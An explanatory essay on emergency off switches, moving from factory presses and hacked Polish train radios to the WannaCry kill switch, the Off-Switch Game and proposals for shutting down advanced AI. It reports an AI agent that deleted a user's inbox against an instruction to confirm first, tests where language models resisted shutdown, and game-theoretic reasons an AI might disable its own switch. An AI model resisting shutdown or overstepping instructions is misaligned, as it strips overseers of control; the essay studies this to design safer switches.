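# Emergency off switches for AI systems: attacks on the switch and the limits of recall

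## What an emergency off switch has to do

An emergency off switch is a device or procedure that lets a person stop an automated system or withhold the permission it needs to continue. A familiar example is the red button on a factory machine. Refineries and chemical plants have more elaborate switches that halt a process when instruments detect a hazard, and US politicians have recently proposed laws that would require something similar for AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a "kill switch" as any way an organisation can rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to harm. This includes both disconnecting a single chip and cutting off a whole data centre.

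The button is a small part of an emergency off switch. For a stop to work, somebody or something has to notice the danger, decide to stop the system, authenticate the stop order (check that it comes from someone entitled to give it), transmit it, carry it out, bring the system to a safe state, and confirm that it has halted. A stop order here means the command to halt, whoever or whatever sends it. The stop can fail at any of these seven steps, so an attacker only has to make one of them fail.

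### Seven steps on a factory press

A mechanical power press goes through all seven in about a second. A motor turns a crankshaft through a clutch, and the crankshaft drives a heavy slide down onto a die, which cuts or shapes a piece of metal. Workers who feed the press may have to put their hands close to where the slide comes down.

A worker might notice a colleague's fingers under the slide of a press, and on some presses a sensor detects a hand in the danger zone. Deciding to stop the press should then take almost no time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international design standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the person taking it not have to think about what the stop will cause.

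The emergency stop button on a press has almost no authentication. It is on or near the machine, and anyone who can reach it in effect has permission to push it. Any protection is against accidents. For example, designers may fit a shroud around the button so that a stray elbow is less likely to set it off.

Pushing the button sends the stop command by opening an electrical contact. Guidance from the European Commission recommends switches with "direct opening action", in which the push itself forces the contacts apart, so a broken spring or a slightly stuck contact cannot keep the circuit closed.

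In a mechanical power press, the clutch and brake carry out the order to stop. For presses that can stop in mid-stroke, *Mechanical power presses*, a rule from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, requires that a momentary touch on the red stop control release the clutch, apply the brake and override every other control. The brake must also engage automatically unless outside power holds it off. On most of these presses, that power is compressed air, as OSHA's *Mechanical Part Revolution* explains. Air entering a chamber engages the clutch and releases the brake, and air leaving it releases the clutch and applies the brake, so a burst hose also stops the press.

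The safe state is a slide that has stopped and stays stopped. The brake has to be strong enough to hold the slide at any point in its travel, and the halt has to last until somebody deliberately resets the button. Resetting the button must not start the machine; somebody has to start it separately.

Confirming the halt looks trivial, since the worker can see the slide. The eye is a poor judge of whether it stopped soon enough, though, and a brake wears. OSHA sets a minimum distance between the danger point and the hand controls or sensor:

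D = 63 × T

The required distance in inches is D = 63 × T, where 63 inches per second is an assumed hand speed and T is the time the press takes to stop, in seconds. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs 12.6 inches. If the brake wears until stopping takes 0.3 seconds, the same press needs 18.9 inches, and controls 13 inches away are dangerously close, even though the button still stops the press. The rule therefore requires some presses to have a brake monitor, which checks every stroke and blocks the next one if the press stops too slowly for the distance.

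### Failed stops and false stops

In a failed stop, the system keeps running even though someone entitled to stop it gave the order or the situation called for a stop. In a false stop, the system halts even though nobody entitled to stop it wanted it to.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), on a small computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the software deleted her entire inbox despite an instruction to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue noticed and decided to stop it while it was still deleting, but she could not do so from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped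 until she killed all the processes on the host computer. Killing the process, unlike typing an instruction, does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

The large-scale false stop came a few weeks later, on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze on the streets of Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. The car doors opened, but a traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries. If the early explanation is right, each car responded to a fault roughly as its designers intended, but so many cars stopping at once left passengers stranded across the city.

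Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. If a sensor stops a machine when a reading passes some threshold, lowering the threshold makes the sensor miss fewer real dangers but react to more harmless readings. The wiring involves the same tradeoff. Suppose two independent stop channels each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed and a 1 in 100 chance of firing without cause in a given period. If either channel alone can stop the machine, the chance of a failed stop is 1 in 10,000, because both channels must fail, but the chance of a false stop rises to about 1 in 50. If the machine stops only when both channels fire, these two probabilities are reversed.

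Checking who is using the switch has a similar effect. A password on the press's stop button would keep out pranksters, but it would also delay a worker who has seen fingers in the press. Stop signals for AI agents are still crude. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested several signals meant to halt malicious agents and found none that spared harmless ones.

A better sensor can reduce both false stops and missed stops, but it costs more. With given equipment, someone has to choose which error to prefer. The choice is easy on an industrial press, because a false stop usually just spoils a part and wastes a few minutes. The designers can therefore leave out authentication and tell the worker not to think about the consequences of stopping the machine. Few of the systems where people now most want off switches can be stopped by mistake with so little harm.

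### Silence and the point of no return

Under stop on command, a system runs until it receives a stop order. Under permission to continue, it halts by itself unless somebody renews its permission in time. The European Union's Machinery Regulation combines the two for remote-controlled mobile machinery. Such a machine must stop automatically if it receives a stop signal, and also if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. (It must stop as well if the driver loses control or if a safety-related part develops a fault.)

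A press can also combine stop on command with permission to continue. The red button provides the first. Two-hand controls amount to the second, because the operators must keep both hands on buttons while the slide comes down, and lifting a hand stops the slide.

The two arrangements differ most when no message arrives. A stop-on-command system keeps running, so a cut cable or a jammed radio can produce a failed stop. A system that needs permission to continue halts when the link breaks, which is a false stop if the operator wanted the work to go on. Neither arrangement removes the trade-off between failed stops and false stops, but the choice of arrangement determines which one a broken link can cause.

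A stop decision also differs from a go decision because it comes when something is already under way, and some machines can't be stopped at that point. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* describes an older kind of press with a "full revolution" clutch. Once an operator trips it, the clutch cannot disengage until the crankshaft has gone almost all the way round and the slide has made a full stroke, so a stop button could not interrupt the stroke.

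For a full-revolution press, OSHA requires the protection to be in place before the stroke starts. The distance formula stays the same, but it uses the longest time the die could take to close after the trip instead of the stopping time. For a clutch with one engaging point, that is the time the crankshaft takes to make one and a half turns. At 60 turns a minute this is 1.5 seconds, so the two-hand trip must be more than 94.5 inches (nearly eight feet) from the die, too far for anyone to trip the press and reach the die before it closes. The press that stops in 0.2 seconds needed about one foot. As with the full-revolution press, any precautions with a shell have to come before it is fired.

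When an AI system needs repeated permission to continue, the distinction between deciding to stop it and deciding to let it run is less clear. Each renewal is a small decision to let it run, and a person who does nothing has in effect decided to stop it.

### When halting is the danger

The safe state is the condition a system should be in after a stop. For a press, this is close to "off", but ISO makes exceptions even for machinery. A magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, may need to stay powered so that the piece does not fly loose. An emergency stop must also not disable fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person. Both the ISO standard and the European Union's regulation exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

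An aircraft in the air has no safe "off". It has to land first, which takes working engines or at least enough height to glide. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad, and within seconds both engine fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, according to the investigators' preliminary findings (Fortune, 2025). Crews use the same switches to shut the engines down on the ground. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) reports that the pilots had both switches back at RUN within 10 to 14 seconds and the engines had begun to restart, but the aircraft had lost power at only 625 feet and hit the ground 29 seconds later. The crash killed 260 people. Why the switches moved remains unknown. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End* (2026) reports that India's government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the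 investigation was in its final stage.

An off switch for a weapon also has to deal with the warhead. A loitering munition is an armed aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. Cutting its motor brings it down wherever it is, possibly still armed. To make it safe, the switch has to disarm it and bring it down where the wreck will hurt nobody.

Shutting down a model used only for chat does little harm beyond cutting off an answer mid-sentence. When the same model handles payments or runs part of a power grid, shutting it down also stops other people's work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, cites two texts that address this problem. The EU's AI Act describes a "stop" button that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", and a vetoed California bill would have required developers to consider whether a full shutdown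 might disrupt critical infrastructure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives driving as an example of a task that another system must take over after a shutdown.

A stopped robotaxi is safe if it is parked but not if it is standing in a traffic lane. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing in March that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves. The European Union's regulation lets the remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery order it to move to a safe position and a safe state, as well as to stop and start.

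### Stopping is not undoing

When Yue killed the processes, the deleting stopped, but that did not restore the messages already deleted. Stopping a system prevents further effects. Reversing what it has already done is a separate job that may need other tools or may be impossible. If the slide of a press stops on someone's hand, the emergency stop has worked correctly, but somebody still has to raise the slide. ISO's emergency-stop standard does not cover reversing motion, though it allows a machine's stop to include it.

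Recall means undoing a launch or release by aborting it, or by diverting, bringing back or disarming what was released, or making it self-destruct. It works only while there is still something to call back. Halting an AI agent doesn't recall emails it has already sent or payments it has completed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that switching off an AI system may not even stop the wider process it started, let alone reverse the consequences.

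### Who might work against the switch

Besides faults, wear and haste, a switch may also face adversaries. An outside attacker has no legitimate access and has to break in, forge an order or block one. An insider already has access to some part of the arrangement, perhaps the button itself. A rival state can combine both methods and bring far more money, equipment and patience. The outside attacker could also be an AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how to secure an AI off switch against both hackers and a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with its makers') that might use the switch to shut off other AI systems.

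The last possible attacker is the system being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can disable its own switch before a person presses it, and shows that a robot which takes its objective as given has an incentive to do so unless the person is perfectly rational. Yue's agent is not an example, since by her account it had lost an instruction. But a system that does work against its own shutdown is already in a position to interfere at the step where a person's order has to stop it.

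## Why an adversary attacks the switch

An adversary attacks an off switch either to block it, so that a harmful system keeps running, or to trigger it, so that the owner loses a working system. A criminal whose malware is spreading wants to block the switch, while an army facing a fleet of drones wants to trigger it. An enemy able to send a missile's destruct command would not have to shoot the missile down.

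Jamming a radio link can block a stop if the machine waits for a stop command, or cause a false stop if the machine needs continued permission to run. A false stop hurts the owner at once, while a blocked switch makes no difference until somebody needs it. An attacker who disables a plant's safety shutdown, as the attackers behind the TRITON malware could have done at a petrochemical plant in 2017, has to wait for a dangerous condition or cause one.

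### The attacker's calculation

For an attacker who cares only about gain, an attack on a switch pays when

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is what the attacker spends and risks by trying, including possible punishment. The expected gain, p × V − C, must also exceed the gain from the best alternative, such as attacking the system directly.

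Suppose an army faces 1,000 enemy drones, and disabling each one is worth 20,000 dollars to it. Shooting a drone down costs 18,000 dollars, which leaves a gain of 2,000 per drone, or 2 million for the fleet. But the drones all share one off switch. An attack on that switch costs 2 million and succeeds 30% of the time. Success disables the whole fleet, which is worth 20 million, so the attack gains 0.3 × 20 million − 2 million = 4 million on average, twice the gain from shooting the drones down.

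Now suppose the owner splits the fleet into ten groups of 100, each with an independent switch that is as easy to break as the old one and costs as much to attack. A successful attack is now worth only 2 million. With a 30 percent chance of success, each attempt gains 600,000 on average, which is 1.4 million less than it costs, so the army goes back to shooting.

The owner needs fewer than ten groups. With two, an attack on either switch gains the attacker 1 million on average, the same as shooting down the 500 drones that switch controls. An attacker who can try the switch first and shoot only if that fails is harder to deter, so the owner then needs three groups.

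This assumes the switches are independent. If all ten run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it on all of them for the cost of one attack, which would bring the expected gain back to 4 million.

Splitting the switch also makes it harder for the rightful operator to stop every drone. Suppose each switch works 99 times in 100. With a single switch, one emergency in a hundred leaves all 1,000 drones flying. With ten independent switches, each controlling 100 drones, all ten will almost never fail together, but the chance that all ten work is only 0.99^10, or about 90%. Roughly one emergency in ten therefore leaves at least 100 drones flying. The average number still flying is ten in both cases, but if even one armed group over a city would be a disaster, splitting the switch makes it almost ten times as likely. The operator also has ten sets of credentials to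 guard, ten orders to send and ten halts to confirm, and an enemy has more people to bribe.

### Trains that anyone could stop

Splitting a switch lowers V, but this does little good if C is close to zero, as it was on the Polish railways in August 2023.

Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop, in which a radio signal triggers the brakes of the trains that receive it. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the signal is neither encrypted nor authenticated and that the instructions for producing it are public. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody transmitted it in West Pomerania, in north-west Poland, and delayed more than 20 trains. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported the next day that the domestic security agency was investigating. Railway staff in several places reportedly also heard the Russian national anthem and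 a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios.

On the Sunday, three more transmissions stopped several trains around Białystok, at the other end of the country. Police arrested two men there the same day, aged 24 and 29, the older of whom was a serving police officer. Prosecutors charged them with offences that carry up to eight years in prison. According to Radio Poland's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023), the force dismissed the officer and a court approved three months' detention for both men. False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

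The false stops continued after the arrests. By 1 p.m. that Tuesday, another 25 trains had halted in four provinces other than the two where the stops began, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

People disagreed about the motive. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity news site, called the incidents "pranks" and objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had needed to break into anything. Paweł Szefernaker, a deputy interior minister, saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior security official, alleged that the sabotage was in support of Russia, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). On Polish radio he said more cautiously that many incidents might be the work of Russian intelligence but that there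 was no reason for panic. The anthem is consistent with either a Russian operation or a joke about one. Trains were still halting in other provinces while the two suspects were in custody, so several unconnected people were probably involved, and they may not have shared a motive.

The attacker's motive hardly affects the calculation. An attack that costs almost nothing and nearly always works is worth making for any V above zero, even if the attacker gains only amusement. The remaining deterrent is the risk of punishment, which seems to have been small for years. About five years before these incidents, Orszulak reported in *Raport Najwyższej Izby Kontroli w sprawie bezpieczeństwa na kolei nie jest najlepiej* that, according to Poland's state auditors, people had misused a poorly secured railway warning system, apparently this one, almost 2,000 times in five years, or about once a day. The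 Polish rail magazine Z Biegiem Szyn quotes the auditors as finding that misuse grew every year and that the railway guards had little success tracking down the culprits. In April 2025 the police caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on the bridges of Wrocław for more than a year, according to Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025).

Sources also disagree about how much harm the false stops do. Ireneusz Merchel, who ran the company in charge of the tracks, told the Polish Press Agency in 2023 that the stops delayed passenger trains by from under a minute to somewhat over ten minutes, and never endangered anyone. The auditors thought misuse created a danger of accidents, and the security agency accused the man in Wrocław of risking a large-scale disaster. Merchel's account is plausible for a typical false stop, because signals normally keep other trains away from one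 that has halted. It is less reassuring when someone repeatedly chooses to stop trains on bridges.

Adding authentication is possible but slow. Merchel estimated that replacing the old analogue radios would cost about 200 million zloty, mostly to the train companies, and promised to speed up the work. In January 2025 Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the railways could switch the old system off only when a new digital radio network was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The network then covered about 1,600 kilometres of line, and a project for some 13,800 was under way. The ministry could give no completion date because the track company and its contractor were in mediation. The track company was also planning to study a modified signal that would be harder to imitate.

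The railway checks whether a stop signal was genuine after the train has stopped. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Merchel describes how the dispatcher contacts the driver at once, and if the signal was false, the trains move on within minutes. This is a sensible compromise for trains, because the check doesn't slow a real emergency stop and a prank delays trains by a few minutes. Checking afterwards would not help with a drone that had already crashed.

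### The WannaCry kill switch

The adversaries in the WannaCry case wanted the shutdown to fail. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it carried ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. It began to spread on 12 May 2017, and within hours British hospitals were turning patients away.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, noticed an unregistered web domain in the worm's code and registered it, as he often did to measure how far malware had spread. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written by Hutchins under his online name, explains that this stalled the attack because each new copy of the worm first tried to connect to that domain and encrypted the computer only if the connection failed. According to a 2019 TechCrunch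 account, Hutchins and his colleague Jamie Hankins needed about 45 minutes to work this out, and for part of that time feared that registering the domain was causing the infections.

The worm's makers probably never intended to build an off switch. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes the worm's check for a reply from the domain as presumably a botched attempt to detect researchers' test environments. But the check worked as stop on command, because a reply stopped the worm. Without a reply the worm carried on, so anyone who could knock the domain's servers offline could start the outbreak again.

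Somebody tried to disable the switch the next morning by flooding its domain with junk traffic from a network of hijacked internet-connected devices. More floods followed over the next days, and the company's system automatically rented extra servers to absorb them. By the early hours of 16 May, the researchers had handed the domain's protection to Cloudflare, a company that specialises in withstanding such floods. A month later, Neino (2017) told the US Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* that his company was still under constant attack by people trying to disable the switch.

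Neino told Congress that this one domain had already stopped more than 60 million infection attempts, which could have hit at least 10 to 15 million separate systems. The largest burst he reported came almost four weeks after the outbreak, when the switch blocked about 275,000 attempts in two days at a single American hospital, which very likely never noticed. These are rough estimates by the company that ran the switch. In May its analysis put the number of systems hit before the switch came on at a few hundred thousand, and in June Neino put it at one to two million. Even if the lower figure is right, an outage could have done widespread damage.

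The attackers don't seem to have stood to gain any money. In IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?* (2017), Hutchins says that they probably hadn't written the ransomware and were "just doing it to cause pain". Hankins suggested to TechCrunch that the operators of the network of hijacked devices may have attacked because they disliked the two researchers for publicly tracking it and them. Kryptos Logic pointed out that an attacker bent on the greatest damage could instead release a version of the worm without the check. Nobody seems to have done this in the first weeks, but people did release versions that looked for different domains, which researchers quickly registered too.

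IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch* reports that there was also an attempt to steal the domain. TechCrunch reports that police seized two of the researchers' servers from a French data centre, apparently because they believed the domain was spreading the worm. Cloudflare was still getting a few requests a year to take the domain down for the same reason. These people wanted the worm stopped as much as Hutchins did, but their efforts could have let it spread again.

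Kryptos Logic could not divide its switch as the drone owner could, because every copy of the original worm carried the same address. V therefore stayed enormous, and the company could only add capacity to make an attack less likely to succeed. This worked. Two years later, TechCrunch reported that the domain had never gone down, and Hankins said that it had prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone.

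### Schneier's objection, and the cost of having no switch

In the Polish railway and WannaCry cases, the switch already existed and the problem was how to defend it. In *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008), the American security specialist Bruce Schneier asked whether such switches should be built at all. At the time, carmakers were about to let police shut off engines remotely, and the Pentagon wanted kill switches on aircraft but worried that enemies might have hidden some in its own equipment. Microsoft had applied for a patent on "Digital Manners Policies", under which phones and cameras would follow commands broadcast by the places they were in. For example, a concert hall could silence every phone and a museum could block every camera.

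Schneier argues that a device that obeys remote orders needs an almost flawless system for deciding whose orders count. Someone must decide who holds the authority, who grants it, whether the owner can override an order, and whether the authority can then override the owner. Each arrangement can be abused. A burglar, or a police officer who did not want to be filmed, could send a museum's "no photography" order to a security camera. If the police get special devices that can command others and ignore commands, some of those devices will sooner or later fall into the wrong hands. Getting this right is harder when the scheme covers many kinds of device from many manufacturers. As evidence, he cites the dismal record of copy protection, a simpler scheme of the same type.

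He makes an exception for closed, specialised systems, such as aircraft electronics and military hardware, where he thinks remote authority is comparatively easy to manage. The Polish railway shows that this exception depends on the system being closed as well as specialised. Radio-stop has one purpose and only one industry uses it, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can send the stop signal.

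The reply to Schneier is that leaving out the switch is also dangerous, as a crash on the same railway shows. In August 1980 a goods train set off without permission near Otłoczyn, on a line where a passenger train was coming the other way. The dispatchers knew that the two trains were going to collide but could not stop either of them. Sixty-seven people died. According to Z Biegiem Szyn, the crash led to the decision to introduce radio-stop, and Merchel says the system has since prevented many dangerous incidents. Neino similarly told Congress that WannaCry could have been far worse if there had been no kill switch and no software update available to close the hole it used.

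The reply seems right for trains. Daily pranks that delay passengers by minutes are a nuisance, but one missing switch led to 67 deaths, so it makes sense to keep even a badly protected switch while working on a better one. This depends on a halted train being fairly safe. Schneier's worry deserves much more weight when a stranger can shut off an aircraft engine. His argument is also strongest against devices that accept many kinds of order from many authorities. A switch that can only stop one kind of machine is worth less to a thief, although it may still be worth millions, as in the case of the drones.

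### When the system is the adversary

An AI system might work against its own off switch even if it has no instinct for survival. Almost any task gives it a reason to, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers have reported tests in which some language models resisted shutdown.

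*The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, looks for conditions under which a robot would choose to leave the switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, may be positive or negative. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or presses the switch.

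The robot wants the best outcome for the person, but it does not know exactly what U is.

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one ends in a shutdown worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 on average by leaving the switch alone.

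People make mistakes, of course. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action now goes ahead only a fraction 1 − e of the time, and the bad one slips through a fraction e of the time:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot this unsure should defer even to a person whose judgment is only slightly better than chance.

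The results change as the robot becomes more confident. In this table, only the robot's confidence varies, and the values of the good and bad outcomes stay at +10 and −20.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
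| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | no value of e |

Waiting is useful only because the robot can learn about U from the person's decision, so a robot that is already certain of U learns nothing by waiting. For that robot, waiting is as good as acting if the person never errs, and can only be worse if the person errs at all. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that this holds whatever the value of U.

A robot that is certain but wrong has the same incentive to disable its off switch as one that is certain and right, and the mistaken robot is the one people most need to be able to switch off.

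The paper's own model of human error is more favorable to people than a fixed error rate, because it assumes that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper also gives an example in which ignoring the switch seems right, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the paper says it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button.

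If outsiders can trigger the switch in the game, their forged presses make it a worse guide to what the person wants, because those presses carry no information about U. In the example, a robot that is 99% confident and faces a perfect judge would stop deferring if forgers pressed the switch in a little over 2% of cases. Poor authentication therefore permits false stops and can also give a capable system a reason to disregard real ones.

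A robot made as unsure as possible about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose, and the paper finds that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Designers therefore have to get the amount of uncertainty roughly right, which is difficult.

The guarantee also applies only to a game with one decision and one person, who is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. The argument also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the person. If training has left it with some other fixed goal, its uncertainty about human wishes gives it no reason to wait.

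### Giving an AI the goal of being turned off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, credits earlier versions of the idea to other researchers. The AI would be useless if it could switch itself off immediately, so the shutdown button has to be out of its reach. Its second goal is to do the work people want from it, which it pursues while it is too weak to reach the button. If it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the button and turns itself off, much as a boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

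Conitzer's design puts the AI inside two barriers, with the button between them. The makers build the outer barrier as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. They must set up the inner barrier so that any ability they would worry about also opens it. If they fear that the AI might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down if it visits even once. If they fear that it might learn to manipulate people, they can let it open the barrier by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than real manipulation.

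The scheme has the advantage of not depending on spotting an AI that is trying to hide. Ordinary tripwires monitor for suspicious behaviour, and a capable system may try to avoid them, whereas this scheme is meant to give the system the goal of setting off the tripwire.

Most of Conitzer's paper is about what could go wrong. An AI told to get itself shut down might do so in a disastrous way, or might first change the world to make sure the shutdown succeeds. It might also create other AIs to check that it stays off. Its makers can ask for a quick and graceful shutdown, but that is hard to specify exactly, and training may not produce an AI that pursues the goal they wrote down. They also have to think of every dangerous ability in advance, and an AI that becomes much more capable in one step could get past both barriers before they had tried a weaker version.

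The scheme can also produce a damaging false stop. Conitzer imagines an AI that fails to reach the button for years, while people come to depend on it, and then works out how. Going back to an earlier model might not help if the AI reached the button using a widely published discovery, since the earlier model could use it too. An outsider might also exploit the arrangement. In one version of the proposal, the makers promise the AI a shutdown in return for good work, and anybody else who could reach the button could offer the same bargain for different work.

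Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, but the proof needs four strong assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to open the inner barrier. The makers must test an AI in that range before they build anything stronger. That AI must go straight to the button. The makers must then stop building stronger ones.

The last assumption, about people, may be the hardest to meet. A company whose valuable system has just turned itself off could study what happened, or it could strengthen the inner barrier a little and restart the system. If it keeps restarting the system this way, the valve protects nobody. Conitzer notes that the more usual approach, an AI that lets people switch it off, has the same weakness. It works only if people can tell when the AI should stop and are willing to give up what it is doing for them.

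## The person who decides to stop or go

Conitzer's worry about human judgment applies to any switch that a person controls. To make a real decision, that person needs an early enough warning, trustworthy information, the authority to act, and time to think.

### The time budget

A stop prevents harm only if

T_detect + T_decide + T_transmit + T_halt < T_harm

T_harm is the time from the start of the danger until the damage happens. The other terms are the times needed to notice the danger, decide what to do, get the order to the machine, and bring the machine to a safe state.

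*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests warning displays in a simulation. Other drones fly at a hovering drone from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, so they arrive in about 3.3 seconds. Suppose a warning takes 0.5 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to decide, the radio takes 0.2 seconds to carry the order, and the drone needs 0.8 seconds to get clear. That adds up to 3 seconds, which leaves about 0.3 seconds to spare. If the operator must first spend 1.5 seconds on another drone's alarm, the total rises to 4.5 seconds and the order comes too late.

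Any of the four terms can use up the time budget. Summer Yue decided quickly to stop her agent, but she had to run to another computer to send the order. A loitering munition in its final dive may leave a person no time to act.

The time a person takes to decide is the hardest part of the delay to shorten safely. A faster radio doesn't affect anyone's judgment, but a person given half as long to decide will probably check less. Designers can have people decide in advance what would justify a stop, or let the machine stop automatically and have a person review the stop afterwards.

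Sometimes waiting is dangerous too. An air-defence crew that holds fire to learn more about an approaching object may be hit by it, so the crew has limited time to decide whether or not to fire.

### Approval, veto and automatic stop

A system that needs approval proposes each action and does nothing until a person agrees. A system subject to a veto announces each action and goes ahead unless a person objects in time. A system with an automatic stop halts when it detects a possible danger, and a person then decides whether to restart it.

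| Arrangement | Person absent | Person overloaded | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing happens, even if the action is urgent | Actions wait, or the person approves them unread | A harmful action goes ahead, or a useful one does not |
| Veto | Every action goes ahead | Actions go ahead unchecked | The person lets a harmful action through or blocks a useful one |
| Automatic stop | The machine stays halted | Halted machines pile up, or the person restarts them unread | The danger resumes, or a harmless machine stays halted |

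If 100 cases an hour reach a reviewer who needs a minute for each, the reviewer gets through 60. Under approval, the other 40 actions wait. Under a veto, those 40 go ahead, and if one in 20 is harmful, about two harmful actions an hour get through even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. Under an automatic stop, 40 machines stand idle.

As requests for approval pile up, the reviewer comes under pressure to say yes without looking. Requiring approval looks more cautious than relying on a veto, but it protects no better than an unused veto once the reviewer stops checking the requests.

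An automatic stop removes T_decide from the time budget, so it can work where any person would be too slow. It also causes more false stops, like those of the Wuhan robotaxis, and the tradeoff is worthwhile only if the machine is safe once halted.

### One minute in a Patriot battery

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down.

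The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

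The crew had the authority to hold fire, but it had poor information. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

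The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew also could not know that it was safe to wait, and if the object had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

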